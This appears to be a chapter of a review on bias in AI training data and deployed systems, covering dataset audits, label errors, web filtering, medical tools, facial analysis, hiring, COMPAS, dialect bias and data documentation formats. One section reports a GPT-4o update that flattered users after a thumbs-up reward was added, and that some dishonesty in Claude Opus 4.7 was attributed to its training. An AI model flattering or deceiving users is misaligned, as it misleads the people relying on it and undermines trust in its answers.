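*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) applied the same test to seven web text corpora that developers had cleaned in broadly similar ways. A small language model could tell the corpora apart much better than people could, so small differences in filtering leave a recognisable mark. The marks also appeared in text generated by models trained on these corpora, which is evidence that the models had learned them.

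However, the game compares datasets only with each other, so it cannot detect a bias they all share. If every collection has equally few photographs from rural Africa, the classifier cannot use that shortage to tell the collections apart.

### Chest X-rays from different hospitals

In medicine, a model can use the source of its data as a shortcut to a prediction. If pneumonia is more common in one hospital's data than in another's, a model trained on both can improve its score by recognising which hospital a case came from.

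In *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging*, Dack and Dai (2025) tested whether networks could tell which of four public collections a chest X-ray came from. Three of the collections were American and one was Spanish. They took 100,000 images from each and saved them in the same format and size. They cropped the images to the lungs and covered the top corners, where hospitals often place markers. The table shows the best network's F1 score, which combines the share of a collection's images that the network identified with how often it was right when it named that collection. Guessing would score about 25.

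| What the network saw | F1 score |
|---|---|
| Image cropped to the lungs | 99.3 |
| Lungs and heart only | 99.0 |
| Cropped image, cut into patches and shuffled | 97.8 |
| Outlines of the organs only | 88.6 |
| Cropped image with every pixel shuffled | 62.5 |

Shuffling the patches scrambles the anatomy but preserves the texture, and it hardly lowered the score. Shuffling every pixel leaves only the overall mix of light and dark, but the networks still did much better than guessing. Dack and Dai conclude that the networks relied mainly on brightness and texture, which depend more on equipment and image processing than on disease.

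They also call anatomical structure largely irrelevant. That claim seems too strong given the score for outlines alone. The left lung filled 16.8% of the average image in the Spanish collection and between 12.2% and 13.6% in the others. This difference could come from how staff positioned patients, how they cropped the images, or who the patients were.

*Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found similarly strong signatures in the same four collections, and also reported that disease classifiers performed worse on other hospitals' images. The signatures plausibly contributed to the weaker performance, but the comparison doesn't prove that the classifiers used them.

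### Wrong labels

Other audits check whether the labels are right. The best-known is *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021), which examined the test sets of ten widely used collections of images, text and audio. The method, called confident learning, works roughly like this:

1. Train a classifier on part of the data and have it score the rest, repeating until every example has a score from a model that never trained on it.
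2. For each class, average the probability the classifier gives to that class over the examples labelled with it.
3. Flag an example if its probability for a different class exceeds that class's average.
4. Ask several people which label fits each flagged example.

Suppose pictures labelled "cat" get an average cat probability of 0.8. A picture labelled "dog" with a cat probability of 0.9 would go to the human reviewers.

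The reviewers confirmed 51% of the suspected errors. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels in the ten test sets were wrong, and the figure for ImageNet was at least 6%. The true rates may be higher, because the count excludes errors that the classifier did not flag.

Errors of this size can change which model looks best. Developers usually compare models by their test-set scores, and a large model may score well partly by reproducing mistakes that the training and test labels share. On ImageNet with corrected labels, the small network ResNet-18 would outperform the larger ResNet-50 if the share of originally mislabelled images rose by just 6%.

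Tests for language models have the same problem. In *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema and colleagues had experts recheck questions from MMLU, a popular multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.5% of its questions contained an error, and found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked. The chest X-ray collections get most of their labels from programs that search radiologists' reports for the names of diseases. Dack and Dai note that this method also introduces some errors.

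Confident learning flags a label only when the classifier's prediction differs from it. In the earlier example of a hiring model trained on prejudiced ratings, the helper classifier would learn the same prejudice and flag nothing. The method is good at finding careless mistakes, but an auditor needs evidence other than the labels to find consistent bias.

### What web collections contain

Nobody can read a billion web pages, so auditors of web corpora count words, run classifiers or read samples.

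Auditors made their most serious findings in LAION, a set of collections that link to billions of captioned images. In 2021 Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe found pornography, racist slurs and images of rape in an early version, and later audits found child sexual abuse material. LAION's creators took the dataset down in 2023 and released it again in 2024 after removing the suspected material (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, *Common Corpus*, 2026), but this did not change any models already trained on the earlier data.

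An audit can also find what a dataset underrepresents. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues reported in *No Classification without Representation* (2017) that about 45% of the ImageNet pictures whose country of origin they could identify came from the United States, compared with 1% from China and 2.1% from India.

Text is scarcest in languages with few speakers online, and the text available is often of poor quality. Kreutzer and colleagues (2022) had people read samples from 205 language-specific collections. In many collections, less than half the text was usable, and 15 had no usable text. A developer who judged such a dataset's coverage by its number of languages would greatly overestimate it.

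Langlais and colleagues built a corpus from text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, and deliberately included many languages. It has about 2 trillion tokens, but only nine languages have at least 10 billion each (0.5% of the total).

### Who is removed by filters

Filtering a dataset can further reduce the share of text from groups that are already underrepresented. Google researchers built the C4 corpus from Common Crawl using several filters, one of which dropped every page containing a word on a list of obscenities. Dodge, Sap and colleagues audited C4 in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) and estimated that this filter removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6% in White-aligned English. It also tended to remove pages mentioning gay and lesbian people.

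*What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) compares seven filters on the same text. Five are safety filters. Two of these are word lists, the obscenity list from the photo agency Shutterstock and a list of hate terms from HateBase, and the other three are classifiers that score how toxic a sentence is. The remaining two filters are quality filters, which keep documents that resemble Wikipedia or OpenWebText, a set of pages that users of the forum Reddit recommended.

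They applied these filters to five samples of English web pages from August 2024, each with about 103,000 documents. To see whom the filters affected, they used software to find people's names in the documents and matched the names to a list of 10.8 million people from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. They then sorted the people by gender and by whether their origin was Western or "post-colonial", a category that includes ethnic minorities in Western countries, such as African Americans.

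The average sample mentioned such people 128,025 times. Western men accounted for 67% of the mentions, Western women for 17%, post-colonial men for 12% and post-colonial women for 4%. The table shows the share of each group's mentions that each filter removed.

| Filter | Western men | Post-colonial men | Western women | Post-colonial women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutterstock word list | 2.3% | 1.6% | 4.2% | 3.0% |
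| HateBase word list | 0.4% | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.9% |
| Perspective classifier | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.13% | 0.11% |
| FastText classifier | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| Profanity-check classifier | 0.21% | 0.22% | 0.89% | 0.52% |
| Resembles Wikipedia | 15.1% | 17.2% | 12.7% | 11.2% |
| Resembles OpenWebText | 44.6% | 42.6% | 33.1% | 33.4% |

All five safety filters removed mentions of women at a higher overall rate than mentions of men, though for Perspective the difference is tiny. Stranisci and Hardmeier conclude that safety filters systematically worsen the underrepresentation of women. However, the effect on the overall balance is small. Even the Shutterstock list, the strictest of the five, lowers women's share of all mentions only from 21.5% to 21.2%. The filter based on OpenWebText raises it to 24.7%, because it removes so many mentions of men.

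The safety filters removed mentions of women in some occupations more than others. Among the Western women whose mentions were removed, the most common occupation was pornographic actor, which is not among the top five in the unfiltered text. For post-colonial women, "model" was among the occupations removed most often. The men whose mentions were removed had much the same occupations as men in general. As Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge, a developer may well want to remove pornography, but the developer should know whom else the filter affects.

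Origin had no such consistent effect. The Shutterstock list, whose most frequent matches were sexual words, removed more mentions of Western people, while the HateBase list removed more mentions of post-colonial people. The most common HateBase matches included the harmless phrase "married to", as well as "slave" and "blacks", which occur in histories of slavery as well as in racist abuse.

The filters often flagged different sentences as harmful, so the choice of filter determines which kind of harmful text is removed. Profanity-check, for example, flagged only 36% of the sentences that the FastText classifier flagged.

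Quality filters were no substitute for a safety filter, because they increased the share of harmful sentences in the text. The quality filter based on OpenWebText kept 55% of all sentences but 69% of those that a safety filter had flagged. The one based on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and at least 90% of the harmful ones.

The experiment probably understates what happens in practice. Stranisci and Hardmeier applied the word lists sentence by sentence, whereas C4's developers discarded a whole page if it contained a single listed word. They also counted only people with an entry in Wikidata, which contains more men than women and more Westerners than other people. Their count leaves out sentences about "Muslim women" or "my gay brother", which name nobody in the database, and it doesn't consider the dialect a page is written in. They did not train a model on the filtered text, so the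 effect on a model's answers is unknown.

### A tool for screening medical data

The audits so far look for a particular kind of fault. Researchers at Johns Hopkins University and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, built a more general tool called G-AUDIT. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues, 2025) describes how it works. ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported the study's journal publication in July 2026.

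The tool gives two scores to each recorded attribute of the data, such as a patient's age or the year of a scan. An attribute is a likely shortcut only if both scores are high.

Utility measures how much the attribute reveals about the label:

utility = H(label) − H(label, given the attribute)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. Suppose two cameras each took half of the pictures in a set of skin lesions, and 80% of the lesions photographed with one camera are malignant, compared with 20% for the other. Half of all the lesions are therefore malignant, so the uncertainty about whether a lesion is malignant is 1 bit. Knowing which camera took the picture reduces it to 0.72 bits, so the camera's utility is 0.28. The tool also adjusts the score for the agreement expected by chance.

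Detectability measures whether a model could predict the attribute from the input. The tool trains a helper model to predict the attribute and tests it on examples not used in training. If the disease might reveal the attribute, the tool trains separate helpers for malignant and benign lesions, so that neither can predict the attribute just by recognising the disease.

Drenkow and colleagues first applied the tool to 25,331 images of skin lesions.

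| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The riskiest attributes were unrelated to the patient. The helper models could detect an image's original height even though every image had been resized, probably because height correlates with the camera or clinic. Even a utility of 0.05 would mean, in a balanced example with two cameras, that about 63% of one camera's lesions are malignant and 37% of the other's.

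The zero for skin colour means that skin colour does not predict the diagnosis in these data, so it is no use as a shortcut. It does not make the dataset fair to people with dark skin. A model trained on few examples of dark skin could still do badly on it, and neither score measures that.

The second dataset had 5,201 excerpts from medical records, labelled for language that stigmatises patients. In two of the three tasks, the clinical specialty had more utility than the patient's race or sex. But all the obstetrics and gynaecology patients were women and about 95% of the paediatric patients were Black, so a model that relied on specialty could still treat patients differently by sex or race.

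The third dataset held 34,386 records from intensive care, and many of its most detectable attributes were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature. Whether staff took a measurement can indicate how ill they thought the patient was.

Drenkow and colleagues translated the scores into possible harm by adding an artificial mark to the data and varying how strongly it was linked to the label. They then tested the trained models on data in which the link was reversed. When the mark had about the same utility as the riskiest real attributes, the models' AUC fell by about 0.2. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The drop is a worst case because the mark was perfectly visible and the reversal affected every test example.

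The tool can score only attributes that somebody recorded. The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training* gives the example of a cancer clinic whose photographs often include a ruler, because doctors there track the growth of tumours. If the dataset has no column for rulers, an auditor has to think of adding one. People also have to judge whether a high-scoring attribute is a fault, since a real symptom would also score highly on both measures.

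Some evidence suggests that the scores predict what models learn. *Data AUDIT* (2023), which introduced the method, checked it against hundreds of trained models and found that it reliably identified almost invisible marks that biased them. In the skin-lesion data, Drenkow and colleagues could also recover the year of collection almost perfectly from the activations of a model trained only to recognise malignancy. But a model can encode the year without using it to make a diagnosis. To find out whether a model uses a suspected clue, a developer has to test it on images in which the clue and the diagnosis are unlinked, or compare its errors with and without the clue. In one such comparison, described by The Jerusalem Post, a model that had learned to associate doctors' skin markings with cancer gave 40% more false alarms when the markings were present.

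## Bias and failures observed in deployed systems

Researchers usually test a deployed system without seeing its training data. They can often establish who gets the wrong answers, but they can only guess at the cause unless somebody changes the data or the label and tests the system again.

### Facial analysis

In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested three commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph, made by Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++). The test portraits showed 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries, grouped by gender and skin type. Overall, the programs were wrong for 6% to 12% of the portraits. The error rate was never above 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women.

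The likely cause is representation bias. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80% and 86% of two public collections that researchers used to test face analysis, but the companies kept their own training data secret. Differences in photo quality could also have caused the gap, so Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which included a wide range of skin types, and found the same pattern.

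All three companies released new versions, and in *Actionable Auditing* (2019) Raji and Buolamwini tested them on the same portraits. The table shows the error rates.

| Company | Lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 0.0% | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 0.8% | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 0.3% | 34.7% | 17.0% |

Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, still misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of the darker-skinned women in 2018, so general progress in the field cannot explain all of the improvement. The publicity probably helped. Microsoft said it had added more varied faces to its training data, but it had also improved the classifier, so the fall in errors does not show how much the data contributed. In 2022 the company announced it would withdraw gender prediction.

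### A health-care algorithm with the wrong label

In *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied a commercial program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra care. Unlike Buolamwini and Gebru, they had the algorithm's inputs, its label and the patients' medical records. The program predicted each patient's medical spending and used this as a measure of need, which makes spending a proxy label.

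"Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations" (2019) compared about 6,100 Black and 43,500 white patients at one hospital, which used an algorithm's predictions of spending to select patients for extra care. Patients who scored at or above the 97th percentile were selected automatically. At that threshold, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients generated about $1,800 less spending a year than white patients with the same number of illnesses, partly because they had less access to care. The algorithm predicted spending about equally well for both groups, so testing the accuracy of those predictions would not have revealed the bias.

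The researchers then trained new models on the same patients with the same inputs but different labels. Black patients made up 14.1% of the group with the highest scores when the label was total spending, and 26.7% when it was the number of active chronic illnesses. Only the label differed between the models, so it must have caused the difference. Working with the manufacturer on data from 3.7 million patients, the researchers also tried a label that combined health with spending. With this label, the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, fell by 84%.

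No other well-known case has causal evidence this strong. The new label is also imperfect, because people who seldom see a doctor have fewer illnesses on record.

### Hiring

In October 2018 Reuters reported that Amazon had abandoned an experimental program that rated job applicants from one to five stars. According to people who knew the project, engineers had trained it on CVs sent to the company over ten years, mostly by men. The program marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and those of graduates of two women's colleges. The engineers made it ignore those terms but could not be sure that it wouldn't discriminate in other ways. Amazon disbanded the team. The company said its recruiters had never used the program to evaluate candidates.

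There is little evidence about why Amazon's program penalised the word "women's". Reuters relied on anonymous accounts, and Amazon published no error rates and no comparison with a retrained model. A shortage of women's CVs cannot explain the penalty by itself. If the labels had been as favourable to women as to men with similar CVs, the word "women's" would not have helped predict an applicant's prospects. Either past decisions favoured men, or the program scored applicants higher for resembling earlier ones.

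There is much better data on pymetrics, a company that screened applicants for 156 employers by having them play online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed 4.2 million applications that pymetrics' models had scored between 2018 and 2022. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to tell at least 50 of the client's current employees from random people in its database. Applicants therefore scored well if they played like people who already had the job, which makes the label similar to one possible interpretation of Amazon's.

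American guidelines treat a gap between racial groups as possible discrimination if one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's and the difference is statistically significant. Across all applications, the company pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, which is above the four-fifths threshold. The company's own researchers had also reported pooled results of this kind.

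But pooling results across jobs can hide a failure. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each of two jobs. For one job, the model recommends 60% of the white applicants and 40% of the Black applicants, a ratio of 0.67. For the other, it recommends 60% of both groups. The pooled rates are 60% and 50%, a ratio of 0.83, so the first job's failure no longer shows.

When Bommasani and colleagues tested each position separately, 17.6% of the positions with enough data failed the rule for Black applicants, or 10.6% after correcting for the number of tests. Black applicants sent about 26% of their applications to positions that failed the rule for Black people, and Asian applicants sent about 15% of theirs to positions that failed it for Asian people. Only 40% of applicants had stated their race, so the figures for all applicants could differ.

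These gaps appeared although the games did not ask about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model. In a study that pymetrics paid for, external researchers had confirmed that seven models met the four-fifths rule during training. The gaps may have arisen because real applicants differed from the people on whom the company had checked its models, or because 50 employees are too few to show what makes someone good at a job. Comparing selection rates cannot distinguish between these explanations.

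The models also shared data. pymetrics stored each person's results and reused them for any application in the next 330 days, and 42 of its models screened applicants for more than one company. Of the people who applied for ten positions, 4% were recommended for none. If each application had failed independently at the average rate of 42%, only about one person in 6,000 would have been recommended for none. When Bommasani and colleagues ran every model on every applicant, each person got at least one recommendation, so nobody was unsuitable for every job. But if the games measured someone badly, the same results could put that person at a disadvantage with several employers.

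In *Invisible Filters*, Rao, Venkatesan and colleagues (2025) had language models score transcripts of job interviews from Britain and India. The Indian transcripts got lower scores, even after the researchers anonymised them, and the gap was related to features such as sentence complexity. Changing the names in the Indian transcripts to suggest a different gender, caste or region had no significant effect. Removing names from applications may therefore do little if the model's scores depend on how people speak. But the British and Indian candidates also gave different answers, so the gap between the two countries may partly reflect what they said rather than how they said it.

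### COMPAS and conflicting standards of fairness

In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared COMPAS scores with the later records of more than 7,000 defendants in Broward County. Among people who did not reoffend within two years, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants as low risk.

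The tool's developer, Northpointe, replied that a score meant much the same for both groups. Among defendants with medium or high scores, 63% of the Black defendants and 59% of the white defendants reoffended. Both sets of figures are correct, and they conflict because reoffending was more common overall among the Black defendants (51%) than among the white defendants (39%).

Suppose a tool flags some people as high risk in two groups of 1,000 people each. In both groups, 60% of the people it flags reoffend, and it flags 60% of those who reoffend.

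- In group A, 500 people reoffend. The tool catches 300 of them and flags 500 people in all. The other 200 are false alarms, which is 40% of the 500 people who do not reoffend.
- In group B, 300 people reoffend. The tool catches 180 of them and flags 300 people in all. The other 120 are false alarms, which is 17% of the 700 people who do not reoffend.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair Prediction with Disparate Impact*, gives the general relationship:

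false alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − v)/v × c

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends, v is the share of flagged people who reoffend, and c is the share of reoffenders the tool flags. If p differs between groups while v and c are the same, the false alarm rates must differ, unless the tool never raises a false alarm. To lower group A's rate to 17% while keeping v at 60%, the tool could flag only 26% of A's reoffenders, compared with 60% of B's. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for scores that give a probability instead of a yes or no.

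Any imperfect tool that meets the other two standards will have a gap in false alarms when the base rates differ, so the gap alone is not evidence of faulty training data. Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that a model using only a defendant's age and number of earlier convictions was about as accurate as COMPAS and had a similar racial gap in false alarms, so such a gap can arise without anything specific to COMPAS's secret formula.

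Recorded reoffending is only a proxy for actual reoffending, and uneven policing may account for part of the difference between the recorded rates of 51% and 39%. If so, a more accurate label would reduce the conflict, but a court would still have to choose between the standards if the true rates differed.

### Dialect and accent

Biases in language models are harder to find when they depend on how a person writes. In *AI Generates Covertly Racist Decisions about People Based on Their Dialect* (2024), Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed models short texts in African American English and Standard American English versions with the same meaning, then asked what the writer was like without mentioning race. The traits the models linked with African American English were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans that earlier experiments had recorded in people. When asked about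 African Americans directly, the same models gave more positive answers.

These associations also affected the models' hypothetical decisions. The models gave writers of African American English less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the text was the only evidence, they convicted 69% of those writers, compared with 62% of writers of standard American English. Training on human preferences reduced the openly stated stereotypes but not the hidden ones.

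Later researchers have found similar patterns in other varieties and languages. Abdullah and Orji told Smith (2026), in *Studying covert dialect bias of large language models*, that they tested ten open models with sentences in four varieties, including Nigerian Pidgin. They measured how likely each model was to call the writer "reliable" or "irresponsible" as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate. They chose housing because earlier telephone experiments had found that American landlords offered fewer viewings to callers who sounded Black. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) reports that the models can associate different dialects with different stereotypes. The method detects bias that ordinary tests of a model's answers would miss, but a small shift in probability may not change any decision.

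*Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) found negative associations with dialect speakers in every model tested. Unlike in the American research, telling a model that someone spoke a dialect increased the bias more than showing it a text in the dialect. Preference training may have made models less likely to express bias about race, but not about speakers of German dialects.

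Most studies of bias in deployed systems show that a bias exists without testing whether the training data caused it. In 2024 researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, compared ChatGPT's replies to several varieties of English. According to the German broadcaster DW, replies to varieties such as Indian, Irish and Nigerian English were 18% worse for stereotyping and 25% worse for demeaning content than replies to American or British English. The researchers also found that ChatGPT imitated varieties with many speakers, such as Indian English, more often than Jamaican English, which suggests that the amount of training text in each variety matters.

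Yang (2026), in *The Dialect Tax*, looked for the stage at which differences in performance between dialects arise. Models up to GPT-5.5 still solved fewer reasoning problems when they were written in African American English than when the same problems were written in standard English. One possible cause was the tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens. It may store "building" as one token but split "buildin'" into three. On average, texts in African American English needed 0.07 more tokens per word than texts in standard English.

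To test this, Yang made nine models read both varieties one character at a time. The gap in accuracy widened in five models and narrowed in four, with no significant change overall. Differences in how the models split words when reading a question are therefore not enough to explain the gap. But the models had already been trained with their usual tokenisers, so tokenisation may still have had an effect during training.

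Yang also compared how different texts would change a model's parameters. Two versions of the same problem, one in each dialect, would change them in less similar directions than two unrelated problems in the standard variety. What a model learns from text in one dialect may therefore carry over poorly to the other. Both this result and the C4 filter's removal of so many pages in African American English are consistent with an explanation based on scarce data. Yang did not test that explanation directly by training a second model on more text in the dialect and comparing it with the first.

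Speech adds further clues about who is talking. In *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026), two models that accept audio transcribed six English accents about equally well, with errors in roughly 6% to 9% of words, but gave less helpful answers to speakers with Eastern European accents. When asked to name the accent, the models mostly guessed mainstream American English, so asking a model about a speaker's accent would not reveal the bias.

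*Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) found nine audio models relatively robust to demographic factors such as gender, but highly sensitive to the language used and the order of the answer options. This result and the previous one can both be true, because a model may pick the right option for every speaker and still give some of them less useful advice. Neither shows that the training data are the cause.

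### When developers blame the data

Developers, who can see their own training data, occasionally name it as the cause of a failure. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users and encouraged bad ideas. In *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025), the company explained that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer agreeable answers, so a thumbs-up is a poor measure of usefulness. OpenAI believed the new reward had weakened the influence of the main one, which had kept flattery in check.

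The update had done well in automated tests and small user trials. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but no test before release measured flattery. OpenAI had made other changes at the same time, including to how the model used memory and newer data, and it published no comparison with a version trained without the ratings. Its explanation is plausible, but outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

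Anthropic attributed some of Claude Opus 4.7's dishonesty to its business-skills training and left this training out of Claude Opus 4.8. The experiments on insecure code make such a side effect plausible. But successive releases differ in many ways, so comparing two models that differed only in the business training would provide better evidence.

### Whether models amplify bias or mirror it

In *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions*, Marin-Llobet, Lehr and Banaji (2026) argue that language models do more than copy the biases in their training data. They argue that studies typically find stronger biases in the models than in the data or the people who wrote them, that models develop biases absent from their data, and that many biases grow with each generation of models. If models only copied biases, cleaner data would be enough to remove them. Lehr owns equity in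 a company that works on removing bias from models.

The theory and the planted-bias experiments show that a model can amplify the bias in its training data. Showing that a deployed model has done so requires comparing it with that data, but much of the evidence that Marin-Llobet and colleagues cite compares it with something else. Hofmann and colleagues, for example, compared models with people's answers in psychology experiments. People may be more guarded in an experiment than when they write anonymously online, so a model whose answers are harsher than the participants' might still be reproducing the web accurately.

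Even comparing a model's output with its training data can mislead if the prompts differ from the training captions. *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) compared the shares of men and women in Stable Diffusion's pictures of various occupations with those in its training images. The model seemed to amplify the imbalances considerably, but the training captions often mentioned a person's gender, while the prompts did not.

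Suppose a dataset has 100 pictures of lawyers, 60 of them men. The captions mention gender for 10 of the men and 30 of the women, perhaps because people find a female lawyer more worthy of comment. That leaves 60 pictures captioned just "lawyer", of which 50 (83%) show men. A model that copies these pictures will draw men 83% of the time when someone asks for "a lawyer". It has matched the share in the pictures with that caption, but it seems to have amplified the bias when compared with the 60% in the whole dataset.

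When Seshadri and colleagues compared the prompts with more similar captions, most of the apparent amplification disappeared. A user who asks for a lawyer still gets equally skewed pictures, but a developer could reduce this skew by rewriting the captions, without changing the model.

Soetan (2026), in *A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions*, made a similar comparison for text. ClinicalBERT is a language model trained on hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a database of more than 40,000 patients in Boston. Soetan took 98 sentences from the notes, inserted descriptions such as "Black female", and measured how likely the model was to fill a gap with words such as "agitated" or "refused", using the probabilities for white men as the baseline. Soetan then checked whether each difference from this baseline pointed in the same direction as the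 word's frequency in notes about each racial group.

Of 32 significant differences, 21 were opposite to the pattern in the notes. For example, "refused" was about twice as common in notes about Black patients as in notes about white patients, but the model gave it a lower probability for Black women than for white men. Soetan concludes that most of the bias comes from amplification inside the model and that rebalancing the data is unlikely to be enough.

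The audit does not support that conclusion. Soetan uses "amplification" for differences that run against the data, so a model that doubled a difference in the notes would count as merely reflecting it. The audit therefore cannot detect amplification in the usual sense.

The comparison with the notes also seems to rest on a very small sample of text. Every frequency reported for Asian patients is a whole multiple of 4.76 per 10,000 words, as it would be if the sample had only about 2,100 words and no target word appeared more than eight times. "Agitated" never appears in the sample, but a sample of that size would lack the word about 40% of the time even if notes about Asian patients used it as often as notes about white patients.

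The paper's tables list only 17 significant differences. For 16 of them, the tables also give a racial comparison in the notes, and 13 of the 16 differences go in the opposite direction to that comparison. But five of those 13 depend on frequencies that differ by less than 0.3 per 10,000 words, and two depend on words that never appear in the Asian sample. The findings about "refused", "requested" and "declined" for Black patients are firmer, although they are also based on modest counts.

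Even a real mismatch would not show that the bias originated in the model. Soetan grouped the notes by race using a separate table that was not in the training data. The model could learn which words went with which group from a note only if the note mentioned the patient's race. ClinicalBERT also started from a model trained on general text, so it could have inherited an association from that earlier training.

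Marin-Llobet and colleagues have better support for their claim that models can form new biases. They cite experiments in which language models chose between equally good candidates from different social groups and came to favour some groups. The groups were invented, so the training data could not have contained stereotypes about them. The models formed their preferences from the results of their own early choices, much as the policing algorithm did in Oakland. Cleaner training data would not prevent this, but making the models try more candidates from every group might.

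If biases grow from one model generation to the next, that growth is weak evidence about their source, since developers change the data along with the model. But it matters for later models, because people can pass a model's bias on. Marin-Llobet and colleagues describe hiring experiments in which people working with a moderately biased model copied its racial preferences almost exactly, and resisted only when the bias was extreme. If records of such decisions become training data, a bias that began in a model will look like an ordinary human pattern to the next developer.

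Outside researchers could tell these explanations apart if they could test a model at each stage of its training. Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask developers to provide saved versions from successive stages, keep older models available and disclose where their data came from.

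## Formats and laws for documenting data

Even if developers disclosed their sources, as Marin-Llobet and colleagues ask, outsiders would not know how people had selected, labelled and cleaned the data. To foresee a bias in data they did not collect, readers need a record with six kinds of entry:

- Source: who produced the data, where and when. If an X-ray collection combines two hospitals, a reader can ask whether the disease is more common at one of them.
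- Selection: which people or documents the creators included, and why.
- Labelling: what the label measures and who assigned it. The entry "label: yearly medical spending" would have let a hospital ask whether equally ill patients cost the same.
- Processing: what the creators removed or changed, such as every page containing a word on a list of obscenities.
- Known gaps: what the creators know to be missing.
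- Terms of use: the licence, and what the people in the data agreed to.

Readers cannot recover most of this from the data. A column called "need" looks the same whether it holds doctors' judgements or hospital bills.

### Formats that people fill in

Bender and Friedman (2018), in *Data Statements for Natural Language Processing*, designed a format for documenting collections of speech and writing. Creators explain why they chose the texts and describe the speakers' age, gender, ethnicity, native language and social class. They give the same details about the annotators, the people who attach the labels, because annotators' backgrounds affect how they read a text. Creators also have to identify the language with a standard code, such as en-US, and a description, such as English as spoken in Palo Alto, California, because "English" alone is too vague. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two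 conferences in which 33% to 81% of papers did not even name the language they studied, which always seemed to be English.

One of their examples is a set of about 19,000 tweets labelled for hate speech. Its creators found the tweets by searching for contentious terms, starting with suggestions from feminist Facebook groups, and chose expert annotators for their attitudes to feminism. A developer who knows this can expect a model trained on the tweets to be worse at detecting kinds of abuse that the search terms missed. The latest version of the format, in *A Guide for Creating and Documenting Language Datasets with Data Statements* (McMillan-Major and Bender, 2024), has 17 elements instead of the original nine, including new ones for preprocessing, limitations and maintenance.

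*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed a more general format, modelled on the sheets that manufacturers supply with electronic components. Its final version, from 2021, has 57 questions in seven groups: motivation (4), composition (16), collection (12), preprocessing and labelling (4), uses (6), distribution (7) and maintenance (8). The last question in each group is only a request for other comments.

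Gebru and colleagues tried early drafts of the form with product teams at two large technology companies. The teams tended to avoid legal and ethical questions when these were in a separate section, so the researchers spread them throughout the form. On lawyers' advice, they also replaced compliance questions with factual ones so that dataset creators would not have to make legal judgements.

Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains. Creators cannot foresee every use of their data, and they often lack the information about people's race or gender needed to find a bias.

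*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (2018) proposed a standard overview of a dataset's "ingredients", including statistics calculated from the data. Data scientists told the project's team that no single label could suit every use, so *The Dataset Nutrition Label (2nd Gen)* (Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues, 2022) describes a version in which the user chooses an intended use, which someone must have thought of in advance, and then sees the warnings relevant to it. Each warning's colour shows whether anyone knows how to mitigate the problem.

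In *Data Cards*, Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) describe a format they developed at Google while making 22 cards with 12 teams. The cards summarise 31 aspects of a dataset. The format's most useful addition is a way to state uncertainty. Readers told Pushkarna and colleagues that "known unknowns" mattered as much as known facts. If an entry is blank, a reader cannot tell whether the dataset's creators don't know the answer or are withholding it.

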